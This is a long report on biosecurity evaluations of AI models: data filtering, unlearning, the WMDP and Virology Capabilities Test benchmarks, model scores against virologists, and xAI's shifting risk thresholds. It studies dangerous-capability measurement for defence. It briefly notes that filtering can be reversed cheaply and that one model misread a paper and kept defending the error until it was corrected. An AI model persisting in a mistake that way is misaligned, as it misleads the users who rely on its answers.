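Filtering may suit chatbots better than the specialised design tools that biologists use. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. The researchers could reverse the filtering at relatively low cost. They did not release their models or code, and they argue for controls on who can obtain the models or the data.

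### Do AI companies use these methods?

OpenAI removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from GPT-4o's training data, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context, so OpenAI treated it as an extra layer of protection and did most of its safety work after training.

OpenAI used the same filters for its open-weight models, where they matter more. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the training data "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It then deliberately trained the larger model to be dangerous and concluded that this version still did not reach its threshold for high biological and chemical risk. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the filter was responsible, since a model can fall below the threshold for many reasons. OpenAI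 also found that existing open models came close to the altered version on most of the tests, so somebody with bad intentions could have used one of those instead. Both models were also trained to search the web, which can give them information that was filtered out of their training data.

Other companies are harder to assess. EleutherAI lists Meta and Anthropic, along with OpenAI, among the developers that have mentioned filtering for harmful content without giving details. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail, but about a narrower filter that removed personal data and sexual content. It leaves filters for individual harms to future models. Anthropic has not used removable compartments in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

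Unlearning seems to have made less progress. CAIS released its altered models for research, and Anthropic describes the industry's current safeguards as refusal training and classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. This is understandable, because a company that runs its own model can block a virology question from a suspicious user and answer the same question from a hospital, whereas RMU removes the answer for both.

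Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI and had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the big companies could certainly afford to filter, "and who knows if they do it". She attributed their secrecy to competition and worries about copyright. Neither is a good reason to withhold the results, because a company could publish the share of documents it removed, and a small model's scores with and without the filter, without revealing which books it had trained on.

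## How do these groups work with virologists, chemists and biosecurity practitioners?

An AI-safety nonprofit that needs help with biology usually goes to SecureBio or people close to it. For example, CAIS's unlearning method and EleutherAI's filter both began with the same collection of biology papers, which CAIS assembled with SecureBio. These nonprofits have nobody comparable to go to for chemistry. The closest collaborations produced two tests, WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which CAIS and SecureBio built together. Most others consist of a talk, comments on a draft or a few paid questions.

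### The people behind WMDP

The Center for AI Safety lists 57 authors on the WMDP paper. Six listed an affiliation with SecureBio or MIT: Anjali Gopal, Nathan Helm-Burger, Rassin Lababidi, Lennart Justen, Andrew Liu and Kevin Esvelt. At least nine were from Scale AI. By author count alone, a few people from biosecurity had joined a large machine-learning project.

Gopal, Helm-Burger, Justen and Esvelt played a larger part in the paper than the numbers show. They had already worked together on the 2023 study of Llama 2, so they joined as a team with a settled view of the problem. Gopal is listed third, directly after the two lead authors.

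Not everyone affiliated with SecureBio is a bench biologist. Esvelt is a biologist, but Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, describes Liu in his half of Donoughe's farewell article as a computational scientist who has worked on tracing the makers of engineered DNA and screening DNA orders. CAIS also consulted outside biosecurity experts about which areas of biology to cover. It thanks 24 people and two companies at the end of the paper but doesn't give the people's affiliations, so the list doesn't show how many were practitioners.

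Mindy Levine of Ariel University in Israel is the clearest example of a chemist among the paper's authors. There may be others, since the paper lists employers but not fields, and CAIS says that academics and technical consultants wrote the chemistry questions too. But the chemists seem to have taken part as individuals, while the biologists had the backing of an organisation that exists to prevent pandemics.

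### Building the Virology Capabilities Test

WMDP mostly tests what a model knows. SecureBio and CAIS used the VCT to test whether a model could help when an experiment goes wrong, which is when a virologist would normally ask a colleague. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a virologist recalls doing this as a doctoral student, with pictures of cells and gels, lab notebook pages and a list of possible next steps. Each VCT question describes such a situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. One published sample concerns a plaque assay, a standard way of counting infectious virus by the holes it makes in a layer of cells.

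Jasper Götting, a trained virologist, joined SecureBio in spring 2024 to co-lead the project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, supported the project. OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns*, an AI-generated summary, also lists the MIT Media Lab and UFABC, a Brazilian university, among the institutions involved.

SecureBio looked for virologists with at least a year of graduate research, and the ones it found averaged just under six years. Some were still finishing their doctorates, so "expert" here means a competent working scientist more often than a senior professor. SecureBio emailed many of them but had more success recruiting in person. At the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, its staff could explain the project to dozens of people who might have ignored an email from strangers.

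The virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each one, and neither writers nor reviewers knew who the others were. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-virologists who could search the web. It removed any question they could answer, because a model that only repeats what a search would find adds little. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

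The test covers methods that could help make weapons as well as vaccines, and some closely related ones. SecureBio left out general molecular biology, which any life scientist might know, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

AI Frontiers reports that 57 virologists took part in the VCT, while SecureBio reports 68. The smaller number may cover only people whose questions passed the review, though neither organisation explains the difference. The difference hardly affects the results. The VCT is the largest published collaboration between an AI-safety nonprofit and practising virologists. CAIS paid specialists for WMDP, but SecureBio does not say in its announcement whether it paid the VCT's contributors.

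### Comparing the models with the experts

SecureBio asked each virologist which methods they knew best, then gave them questions on those methods that they had not written or reviewed. A specialist in influenza may never have grown a herpesvirus, so a low score on all 322 questions would reflect the breadth of virology more than the specialist's ability. The experts could use the internet, and they scored 22.1% on average.

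The experts' score on the VCT is well above chance, even though it looks low next to the 25% that guessing earns on WMDP. The VCT is much harder to guess because the test-taker must pick out all the correct statements in a list and gets no credit for a partly right answer. With five statements, each of which could be right or wrong, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, so a guesser would succeed about 3% of the time.

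OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. People often set that number beside the experts' 22.1% and conclude that o3 was twice as good, but the two averages cover different questions. The model's average comes from the whole test, whereas the experts' average comes from the parts they had chosen. The fairer comparison takes each expert's own set of questions and scores the model on exactly the same set:

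*share of experts beaten* = (number of experts whose score the model exceeds on their own questions) / (number of experts tested)

OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts tested. AI Frontiers puts it in the 95th percentile, but the difference is too small to mean anything. If the experts all came from the 68 contributors, each one accounts for at least about 1.5 percentage points.

The matched comparison favours the human experts, which makes the models' result more impressive. But SecureBio explains that each correct answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, so an expert who scores 22% has disagreed with colleagues most of the time, even within their own speciality. Some of those disagreements will be mistakes, and others may arise because laboratories use different methods that all work. A model trained on papers, forums and patents from the whole field is well placed to predict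 what a panel of virologists would agree on, and SecureBio describes the models' success as an example of the wisdom of the crowd.

The experts' low average also shows that virologists can be productive without doing well on the VCT. In real laboratories, they succeed by asking other people, trying again and observing the results, none of which the test allows. Cai told an audience of AI-safety researchers that the VCT measures only single exchanges, in which neither the model nor the scientist can ask a follow-up question.

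SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which the models consistently disagreed with the official answer. It has not said whether the models or the official answers were right. Donoughe has since written that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree with one another on supposedly uncontroversial topics, which fits the VCT results.

After the test, SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that could match them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains. It then asked whether they used language models in their work, and they all said no, although models had by then been beating the typical expert for about a year.

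### Who can get the questions

Anyone can download WMDP, but SecureBio controls access to the VCT. It gives the questions free to organisations with a track record in biosecurity or AI safety, including AI companies, universities and government agencies, if export rules allow it. The major laboratories also share the VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*.

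Restricting access to this test makes sense because its questions and answers contain practical advice that a web search won't turn up. Models are also less likely to have trained on its answers than on WMDP's.

Restricting access to the VCT means that fewer people can look for mistakes. Outsiders found the weak biology questions in WMDP within weeks, but the VCT is available mostly to AI companies and other groups in the same field. Read strictly, the access rule might exclude an ordinary virology department with no record in biosecurity or AI safety, even though the answers depend on virologists' judgement. The restriction matters more now that some of the answers are in dispute.

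SecureBio runs a public dashboard of test scores for models from nine companies, covering more than three years. It tests all the models under identical settings, which avoids a common problem with company reports, where each developer runs the same test in its own way.

### Newer models and newer tests

The table puts models in order of release and leaves a dash where the announcements and reports cited here give no figure.

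| Model | Score on the VCT | Experts beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 67% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| o1 | – | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | 52.0% | 100% |

The models' advantage over experts also appears on the VCT's text questions, so the images do not explain it. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models on eight biology tests, ten times each, and used only the text questions from the VCT. The best score on those questions more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025, when o3 scored twice as high as the experts.

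Progress on the full test has slowed since then. The best score rose about ten points in the six months before o3 came out and about eight in the following year. The remaining questions may be harder. Some of the answers may also be wrong or debatable, in which case no model is likely to score close to 100%.

Companies still use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and it has its own section in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The test still distinguishes between models, so it is not saturated in the usual sense. But companies can no longer use it to measure how a leading model compares with virologists, because the model outscores all of them.

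SecureBio has responded by writing more tests. When SecureBio examined GPT-5.5 for OpenAI in April 2026, with the filters on biological content switched off, it used three newer ones as well:

- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%.
- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on viruses that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%.
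- World Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of scientists possess, and the model has to write out its answers. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, and Mueller says that experts score under 15%.

GPT-5.5 beat every expert on all of these except one, who had answered only two of the World Class Biology questions. Other models are harder to rank because many of them refuse to answer. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen test and did better than GPT-5.5 on the rest. To account for refusals, SecureBio scores only the questions a model answers, but a model may well refuse the most specialised questions, leaving an easier set.

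Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory work in virology and microbiology, also spent about 22 hours talking to GPT-5.5 and found things that no fixed test could. One of them gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished follow-up study. In another conversation, it misread a paper and kept defending the mistake until the scientist pointed it out. Checking either answer required someone with access to unpublished results or a close knowledge of the literature.

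That kind of checking will get harder because, as Donoughe points out, experts cannot write the answers for a test of abilities that exceed their own. He suggests asking models to predict the results of experiments, then running the experiments to check the predictions. SecureBio is already working on this. Biologists would then spend less time writing questions for these groups and more time doing experiments. Donoughe concedes that this method won't work for new theories or research directions, whose value may take years to become clear.

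### Who does what

In their work together, SecureBio finds the biologists, decides which topics matter and judges what is too dangerous to publish. CAIS knows how to build a test that the machine-learning field will adopt, and on WMDP it also developed the unlearning method. CAIS also has a much bigger audience. Its *An Expert Virology Benchmark* introduced the VCT to its newsletter readers, and Hendrycks co-wrote a commentary on the VCT for AI Frontiers the same week.

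The two partners describe the result differently. SecureBio says that the VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se", since every technique in it is a standard method that scientists use daily for beneficial work. SecureBio leaves open how much the models would help a beginner and promises laboratory studies to find out. Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott write in AI Frontiers, without these caveats, that "we have now demonstrated that LLMs amplify biorisk".

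SecureBio's version is much closer than CAIS's to what the test measured. The VCT shows that models give good answers to difficult questions about laboratory virology. It only follows that the risk of attack is larger if a lack of good answers was holding attackers back, which nobody tested. Such qualifications can get lost when one partner does the biology and the other does most of the publicity. SecureBio shares CAIS's concern, though, and both organisations recommend that public models withhold expert help with the most dangerous methods while vetted researchers keep access to it.

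The partnership may have peaked with the VCT. SecureBio describes all its later tests as its own work, and Mueller credits the Frontier Model Forum when explaining how the VCT came about, without mentioning CAIS. SecureBio also has less need for a machine-learning partner now that it has its own head of engineering and a team that builds tests of AI agents. One of those tests, ABC-Bench, was accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. CAIS has not similarly replaced what it got from SecureBio, and its recent technical work is on other subjects.

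### The briefer ties

| Kind of tie | Examples | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Joint authorship | CAIS with SecureBio and MIT on WMDP and the VCT | Deep |
| | GovAI with two SecureBio scientists on a forecasting study | One study |
| Paid question-writing | Specialists who wrote for WMDP | Brief, paid by the project |
| Review | Virologists who checked VCT questions | Thorough, but limited to one test |
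| | SecureBio staff who commented on an Epoch AI article | Brief |
| Shared staff | No WMDP author lists both CAIS and SecureBio | None found |
| Joint events | A SecureBio talk at a FAR.AI event | Brief |
| Public endorsement | Pandemic researchers who signed CAIS's 2023 statement | A signature |

The two groups share no staff, which is a little surprising given how much they have done together. Biologists in this field tend to go elsewhere when they change jobs. Donoughe left SecureBio for RAND to work on emergency preparedness and remains a senior adviser to SecureBio. Gopal's name appears on Anthropic's 2025 paper about filtering training data. AI-safety nonprofits seem to bring in biologists only for individual projects. That saves money and probably gets them better people than they could hire, but it leaves no biologist on staff to object to an exaggerated press release.

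CAIS and SecureBio still share a request form for the biology papers behind WMDP, which lists a SecureBio address for anyone who gets no answer.

Biosecurity practitioners and AI researchers can learn from each other at events. At the FAR.AI meeting, Cai explained SecureBio's tests and asked the AI researchers where they thought capabilities were going, because trends in other fields seem to hold in biology too. Such a forecast would be useful to a virologist planning next year's test.

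Review ties are harder to spot, since they usually appear only in the acknowledgements. Ho and Berg (2025), who reviewed eight developers for Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider the VCT much more informative than WMDP. They say that WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz, while the VCT tests the practical knowledge that somebody making a virus would need. Their reasons are good, but they thank Götting, Donoughe and Justen for comments on the article, so their opinion is not entirely independent.

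Nearly every biological tie in the table is with SecureBio. CAIS, GovAI, Epoch AI and FAR.AI have all relied on its people, and EleutherAI has relied on the papers it helped to collect. If SecureBio has misjudged which parts of virology matter most, several apparently separate projects will have made the same mistake.

Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio received a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, on top of the licence fees that AI companies pay for its tests. There is no sign that industry money softened the VCT, whose results were about as alarming as they could have been. Still, SecureBio now depends partly on companies whose models it judges, and it would earn less from its tests if everyone decided that chatbots posed no biological risk.

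### Chemists, inspectors and public-health laboratories

None of SecureBio's tests covers chemical weapons, and this record includes no chemical counterpart to the VCT from any other group. WMDP's chemistry questions remain the main thing AI-safety people and chemists have produced together. The chemists' involvement ended with those questions because CAIS did no unlearning in chemistry.

If Danzig was right that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, a troubleshooting test matters less in chemistry, which is one defence of this gap. Written knowledge would then also be more useful to a chemical attacker than to a biological one, and a chatbot can supply it. That is a reason to involve more chemists, even if they write a different kind of test.

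Academic chemists may not be enough. CAIS's account of a chemical attack includes moving the material undetected and releasing it effectively, and police, customs officers and weapons inspectors know more about those stages than most university chemists do. Yet the WMDP paper lists no affiliation with a chemical-weapons inspectorate such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. That organisation did approach Ekins after his experiment with toxic molecules, but his company is not part of the AI-safety movement.

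Public-health laboratories are missing from the same list and from the VCT announcements. The official bodies that Mueller and Donoughe name as clients or audiences deal with AI or trade: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the European Union's AI Office and a committee that advises on US export controls. Professional societies don't appear as partners either. SecureBio recruited at the American Society for Virology's meeting, but neither SecureBio nor CAIS claims that the society helped design the test or endorsed it.

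These gaps are in what the groups have published, and some ties may have gone unrecorded. Weapons inspectors and government scientists often can't put their names to outside work, and any of the 24 people CAIS thanks for help with WMDP could be an inspector or government scientist.

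## How did nonprofit tests become something AI companies report?

AI companies adopted WMDP and the VCT voluntarily, mostly because running someone else's test is easier than building one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reports both. Anthropic and OpenAI have used the VCT alongside their own tests. High scores have led xAI to add safeguards, but it has dropped the limits it once suggested for the two tests.

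### Why use an outsider's test?

A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a weapon can ask experts to question the model, run a trial with volunteers or give the model a written test. Expert time is scarce, and each new model needs more of it. A written test is expensive to build, but once it exists, software can run it on every new model and grade the answers.

Ho and Berg argue that written tests are the only evaluations anyone can easily compare across companies and over time. Outsiders can usually tell roughly what a score means by looking at sample questions, but companies reveal too little about their other evaluations for anyone to interpret the results.

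An outsider's test is somewhat more credible because the developer did not choose the questions. But the developer usually still runs the test and decides what to publish, so the test is only partly independent.

Each adoption makes the next one more likely. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, chose the VCT for its biology page because the major laboratories already shared it, making it the closest thing to an agreed measure. Outside groups also now grade the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses an independent review panel, and a company that publishes nothing probably won't score well.

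Companies also report tests of knowledge because these commit them to very little and a high score can serve as advertising. xAI says the main purpose of its card for Grok 4.6 is to show where the model is most useful. The biology scores come after those for coding, office work and computer-aided design.

### What the model cards report

The longest series of scores comes from xAI, which reports results on both tests in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), and again for Grok 4.6. xAI switched off its safeguards for these tests, so refusals don't lower the scores. The technology site Notebookcheck reports that the biology and chemistry risk level for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stayed at High, one step below the top. A dash in the table means that the sources cited here don't give the information.

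| Developer | Model and date | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | VCT | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4, August 2025 | 87% | 83% | 60% (text questions only) | Low overall risk with safeguards |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 91% | 90% | 54% | With safeguards, not much riskier than earlier models |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 65.5% | Knowledge below xAI's thresholds |
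| xAI | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 90.0% | 85.3% | 67.4% | Knowledge below xAI's thresholds |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | – | – | 48% | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | – | – | 57.4% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | – | – | 52.0% (run by SecureBio) | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | – | – | – | High risk level |

The WMDP biology score has hardly changed in a year, and it had little room to rise. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI compares its scores with human scores of 61% in biology and 43% in chemistry, both of which GPT-4 had already passed in 2024.

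The VCT scores are hard to compare. xAI tested Grok 4 on the text questions alone and reported 60% for the version it sells to businesses and 71% for the one on its website, without explaining the gap. Eight months later, xAI gave Grok 4's score as 55%, again without explanation. The later score may be lower because it includes the questions with images. Grok 4 did poorly with images, scoring 29% on a separate test of reading scientific figures.

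Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Taken at face value, the table would mean that Grok 4 was better at practical virology in August 2025 than GPT-5.5 was the following April, which would be surprising. The companies may have used different questions or instructions, or let the models think for different lengths of time. For example, SecureBio ran the VCT on one pre-release model at a thinking effort of "xhigh", while xAI tested Grok 4.6 at "high". SecureBio's dashboard avoids this problem and is much better for comparing companies.

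xAI also put Grok 4's text-only score next to the 22.1% that expert virologists averaged, and called the model superhuman at this kind of work. The claim may well be right, but the two numbers come from different sets of questions and don't establish it.

### How xAI's thresholds changed

xAI's most specific proposal was its first. In its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), published that February, it gave example limits of 15% on the VCT and 65% on WMDP's biology questions. It wrote that safeguards would be adequate only if Grok stayed within the stated limits.

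Those limits were very strict. The best model at the time scored 35.4% on the VCT, and GPT-4 had scored 82.2% on WMDP biology. As limits on what a model knows, they would have kept xAI from releasing anything competitive. They make more sense as limits on what the public version will answer, because a refusal earns no marks. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the questions at random and gets a share *a* of the others right. Its score is then

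*s* = (1 − *r*) · *a*

Grok 4.6 gets 67.4% of the VCT right without safeguards, so to score 15% it would have to refuse

*r* = 1 − 0.15 / 0.674 ≈ 0.78

or about 78% of the questions. On WMDP biology the same sum gives 28%. A model that met the VCT limit would be close to useless to a virologist. It is easy to see why xAI did not keep it. xAI had in any case offered the numbers only as examples, for models it had not yet begun to develop, and had left room for exceptions where the benefits of a release outweighed the risks.

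xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) still listed both tests, but by December 2025 xAI based its limit instead on an internal set of harmless and restricted questions that it had written with SecureBio. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. xAI also worked with SecureBio, RAND, the US standards agency NIST and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium to identify the steps its filters should block help with. These include planning an attack, getting round controls on supplies and carrying out certain experiments on pathogens.

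This rule was better than the February one because it limited the help that a member of the public could get without restricting most of virology. But nobody outside xAI could see the questions, and a rule about refusals protects people only while xAI runs the model on its own servers. Readers did at least know what number would count as a failure. xAI said it planned to add limits tied to other tests.

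xAI instead removed its numerical threshold. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, contains none and does not mention WMDP or the VCT. xAI now promises to weigh test results alongside other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and to reach an overall judgement with a margin of safety. This is defensible in principle, because a single score is a poor guide to danger.

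Six weeks later, in the Grok 4.6 card, xAI described its biology and chemistry tests as threshold evaluations under this framework and reported that the model scored below the thresholds. The framework gives no figures, so nobody outside the company can check this or tell whether the VCT threshold is, say, 70% or 95%. Grok 4.6's VCT score was three times the experts' average and more than four times the limit xAI had tentatively proposed 18 months earlier.

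xAI also concludes that the scores indicate "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". Neither test measures uplift, and most of the warnings about chatbots concern people without training. xAI's tone had been more worried a year before. In the Grok 4 card, xAI stated that leading models significantly lower the barrier to making biological weapons, whereas by April 2026 xAI wrote only that they "may".

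The scores still had practical effects. xAI put filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products, and attributed them to Grok 4's strong results in those subjects. It cited test results again when it described the input filters on Grok 4.20, which it called "initial" even though Grok 4 already had some. So a high score can prompt xAI to add a safeguard, although the company has never published how high the score must be.

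### Is either test a "de facto standard"?

A de facto standard is one that nearly everybody follows without having to, and the VCT comes fairly close among the leading Western developers. Mueller and Donoughe call it SecureBio's flagship effort of 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests. But citing a test is a weak form of use, since a company can mention one in a policy without publishing a score. SecureBio also has several tests, so some of the citations may not be to the VCT. No Chinese developer is on SecureBio's list, so calling the VCT a de facto standard for the whole industry would be too strong.

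WMDP is less of a standard among AI companies. It was one of the three most common public tests in Ho and Berg's 2025 review, but xAI is the only company in the table with scores for it. It is much closer to being a standard in research on removing knowledge from models, which was one of the purposes CAIS built it for.

Companies that publish a VCT score don't necessarily base decisions on it. Anthropic reported Claude Mythos Preview's score alongside a trial with human participants and a test of the model's ability to design DNA sequences that evade screening. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds by how much a model would contribute to particular threat scenarios, and distinguishes between attackers with high and low skill. A VCT score could inform that judgement but not settle it. Even xAI, which uses public tests more than the other companies discussed here, has several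 private ones, including a virology test it calls the "Biosecurity VCT".

The law does not appear to require either test. xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with California's transparency law, and took some of the terms in the 2026 version from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The 2026 version lists kinds of evaluation, such as question sets, expert attacks and studies of human uplift, but does not specify which tests to use. xAI's lawyers would presumably have kept WMDP and the VCT in the framework if they had thought that either regime required them by name.

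xAI's attention may also be moving to other tests. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), a post from September, promotes results from the company LatchBio and mentions neither nonprofit test. One of LatchBio's tests mixes routine biology with 46 tasks that look like ordinary research but hide a hazard, for example in a mislabelled file. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model to exceed 50% on both.

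xAI presents this as a success, and compared with its rivals it was one. But on xAI's own set of dangerous biology questions, xAI had reported that the same model refused 100%. The two sets contain different kinds of task, so the gap doesn't mean that xAI's figure was false. It does suggest that a company's own questions can be a good deal easier to recognise as dangerous than requests that somebody has taken trouble to disguise. That is a strong argument for outside tests, and for tests of behaviour as well as knowledge.

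### CAIS's links to xAI and Scale AI

CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI on safety since 2023, reportedly for a salary of one dollar and no shares, to avoid a conflict of interest. He later reportedly became an adviser to Scale AI, CAIS's partner on WMDP, also for one dollar.

Those terms deal with the financial conflict but leave a milder one, because Hendrycks has reason to want xAI to look responsible and to want companies to use tests he helped create. In the Grok 4 card, xAI relies on nine outside tests, four of which come from CAIS or have Hendrycks as a co-author: WMDP, the VCT, a test of honesty called MASK and a test of whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. In its December 2025 framework, xAI also used MASK for the only other numerical limit on Grok's behaviour. The limit was that Grok should be dishonest on fewer than half of the questions, and Grok 4 had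 scored 43%.

xAI also knew about the VCT early. xAI quoted the experts' average in its February 2025 draft, two months before the paper on the test came out. Hendrycks could have told xAI about it, or SecureBio could have shared it as it does with other AI companies.

xAI's connection to CAIS makes its choice of tests a weaker endorsement than the same choice by an unconnected company would be. The connection is not evidence that anyone adjusted the results. SecureBio led the work on the VCT, companies that Hendrycks does not advise also use it, and the scores made Grok look more dangerous, which a test-writer trying to help xAI would be unlikely to want. The unexplained parts of xAI's reports, such as the missing thresholds, are due to xAI rather than the tests.

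Scale AI is in a similar position. It helped write WMDP, and it also does testing for xAI, which reports WMDP results. xAI thanks Scale AI as an evaluation partner in the Grok 4.6 card, and Scale AI tested whether the model refuses radiological and nuclear questions. There is little room for favouritism on WMDP itself, because the questions are public and software marks the answers.

The obvious remedy is disclosure, and one sentence in the Grok 4 card would have been enough. xAI names Hendrycks in the card's references as a co-author of three of the tests, but does not mention that he advises the company.

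### What a full report would include

In August 2025 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, including Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, proposed a reporting standard called STREAM, which initially covers chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Under STREAM, a developer should explain which threat a test is relevant to, how the test was built and scored, and what the developer did to get the model's best performance. It should also compare the results with human performance, explain how they affected its decision, and give enough detail for readers to judge their precision.

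The Grok 4.6 card only partly meets that standard. xAI briefly explains what each test covers, cites the original papers, and states that it switched off the safeguards and set the thinking effort to high. But xAI doesn't say how many times it ran the VCT, what instructions it gave the model, or whether the model could search the web.

There are no margins of error either. If *p* is the share of the VCT's 322 questions that a model answers correctly, the usual 95% margin is

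1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 322)

which comes to about 5 percentage points for Grok 4.6. Its lead of 1.9 points over Grok 4.5 amounts to roughly six questions and could easily be chance. xAI sensibly calls the difference small, but a reader has to work out for themselves that it may be nothing. On another test in the same card, which asks the model to find the most important mistake in a laboratory protocol, the score fell from 87.0% to 79.6%, and xAI does not comment on it.

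The comparison with humans has also disappeared. In April 2026, xAI published human scores for both WMDP and the VCT, and warned that these scores probably underestimate experts who know the specific subject. The sections on these tests in its Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cards give no human scores. The latest card reports 67.4% with no score from practising virologists to compare it with.

xAI's most serious omission is that it didn't say in advance which test results would make it delay a model or add protections. Without such a threshold, it could have reached the same conclusion about Grok 4.6 at almost any score. It could fix this by publishing a single threshold score for each test, as it was prepared to do in its first draft.

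## Do high scores mean that an attack is more likely?

High scores probably mean that an attack is somewhat more likely, but nobody can say by how much. They are good evidence that a model can give useful advice about biology. There is much weaker evidence that this advice enables a beginner to complete real laboratory work, and almost no evidence about whether it leads to attacks.

Ho and Berg came to a similar view in their June 2025 review for Epoch AI, which covered eight developers. They thought the tests gave no strong evidence that chatbots enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that the danger was plausible and the tests revealed too little to rule it out.

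For a higher score to mean a more likely attack, three things have to be true:

1. People can get good advice out of the model. The model may know the answer, but the user has to ask the right question and notice when a reply is wrong.
2. The advice helps them succeed in a laboratory, with living cells and unfamiliar machines.
3. Some of the people it helps want to kill on a large scale, and the help gets them through every other stage of an attack.

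### What the tests leave out

Ho and Berg's review found that automatically marked question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common public ones were WMDP, the VCT and LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's test of research skills. Ho and Berg trust the VCT more than the quiz-like WMDP because it is closer to laboratory practice. They also trust it more than LAB-Bench, part of which asks the model to find mistakes inserted into published protocols, a task that a real attacker could avoid by reading the correct protocol.

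Most of these tests saturate quickly, meaning models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Models scored below human experts on most public biology tests in early 2023 but clearly above them by mid-2025. By then, only the VCT, of the three common tests, still left much room for higher scores.

Low scores are more informative than high ones, so a test becomes less useful once it is saturated, meaning that every leading model passes it. There are then no low scores among the leading models to provide reassurance, and it is still unclear whether the high scores mean that an attack is more likely.

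AI companies have done little to clarify what high scores mean. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) criticizes them for rarely explaining how they get from scores to a conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI judged it only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices and did not say what result would have changed that judgment. Google DeepMind gave six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison.

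Anthropic published more detail, but its threshold for significant extra risk is puzzling. In one of its trials, people with only the internet scored 25% on a plan for acquiring a weapon, and Anthropic set the threshold at five times that score. Ho and Berg point out that this would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic did not say whether they can.

Ho and Berg nevertheless supported Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said only that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, and the test results were enough to support that statement.

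### Do people get useful advice?

The best way to find out is a controlled trial in which some people get a model and the internet, and others get only the internet. The MIT studies of 2023 had no comparison group, but RAND and OpenAI each ran a controlled trial in 2024. Both asked people to write plans for a biological attack and then scored the plans.

Peppin and colleagues summarise two trials. RAND randomly assigned 45 people with varied experience of biology and chatbots to work with or without a model, and those with one did not produce significantly better plans. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and also found no significant difference. The biologists' accuracy improved by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale with GPT-4, and the students' by 0.25, but chance could explain both gains. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific worked on both trials, so they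 are not fully independent of each other.

These trials are now mostly of historical interest. The models were much weaker than today's, and RAND's participants used ordinary public versions that often refused to help.

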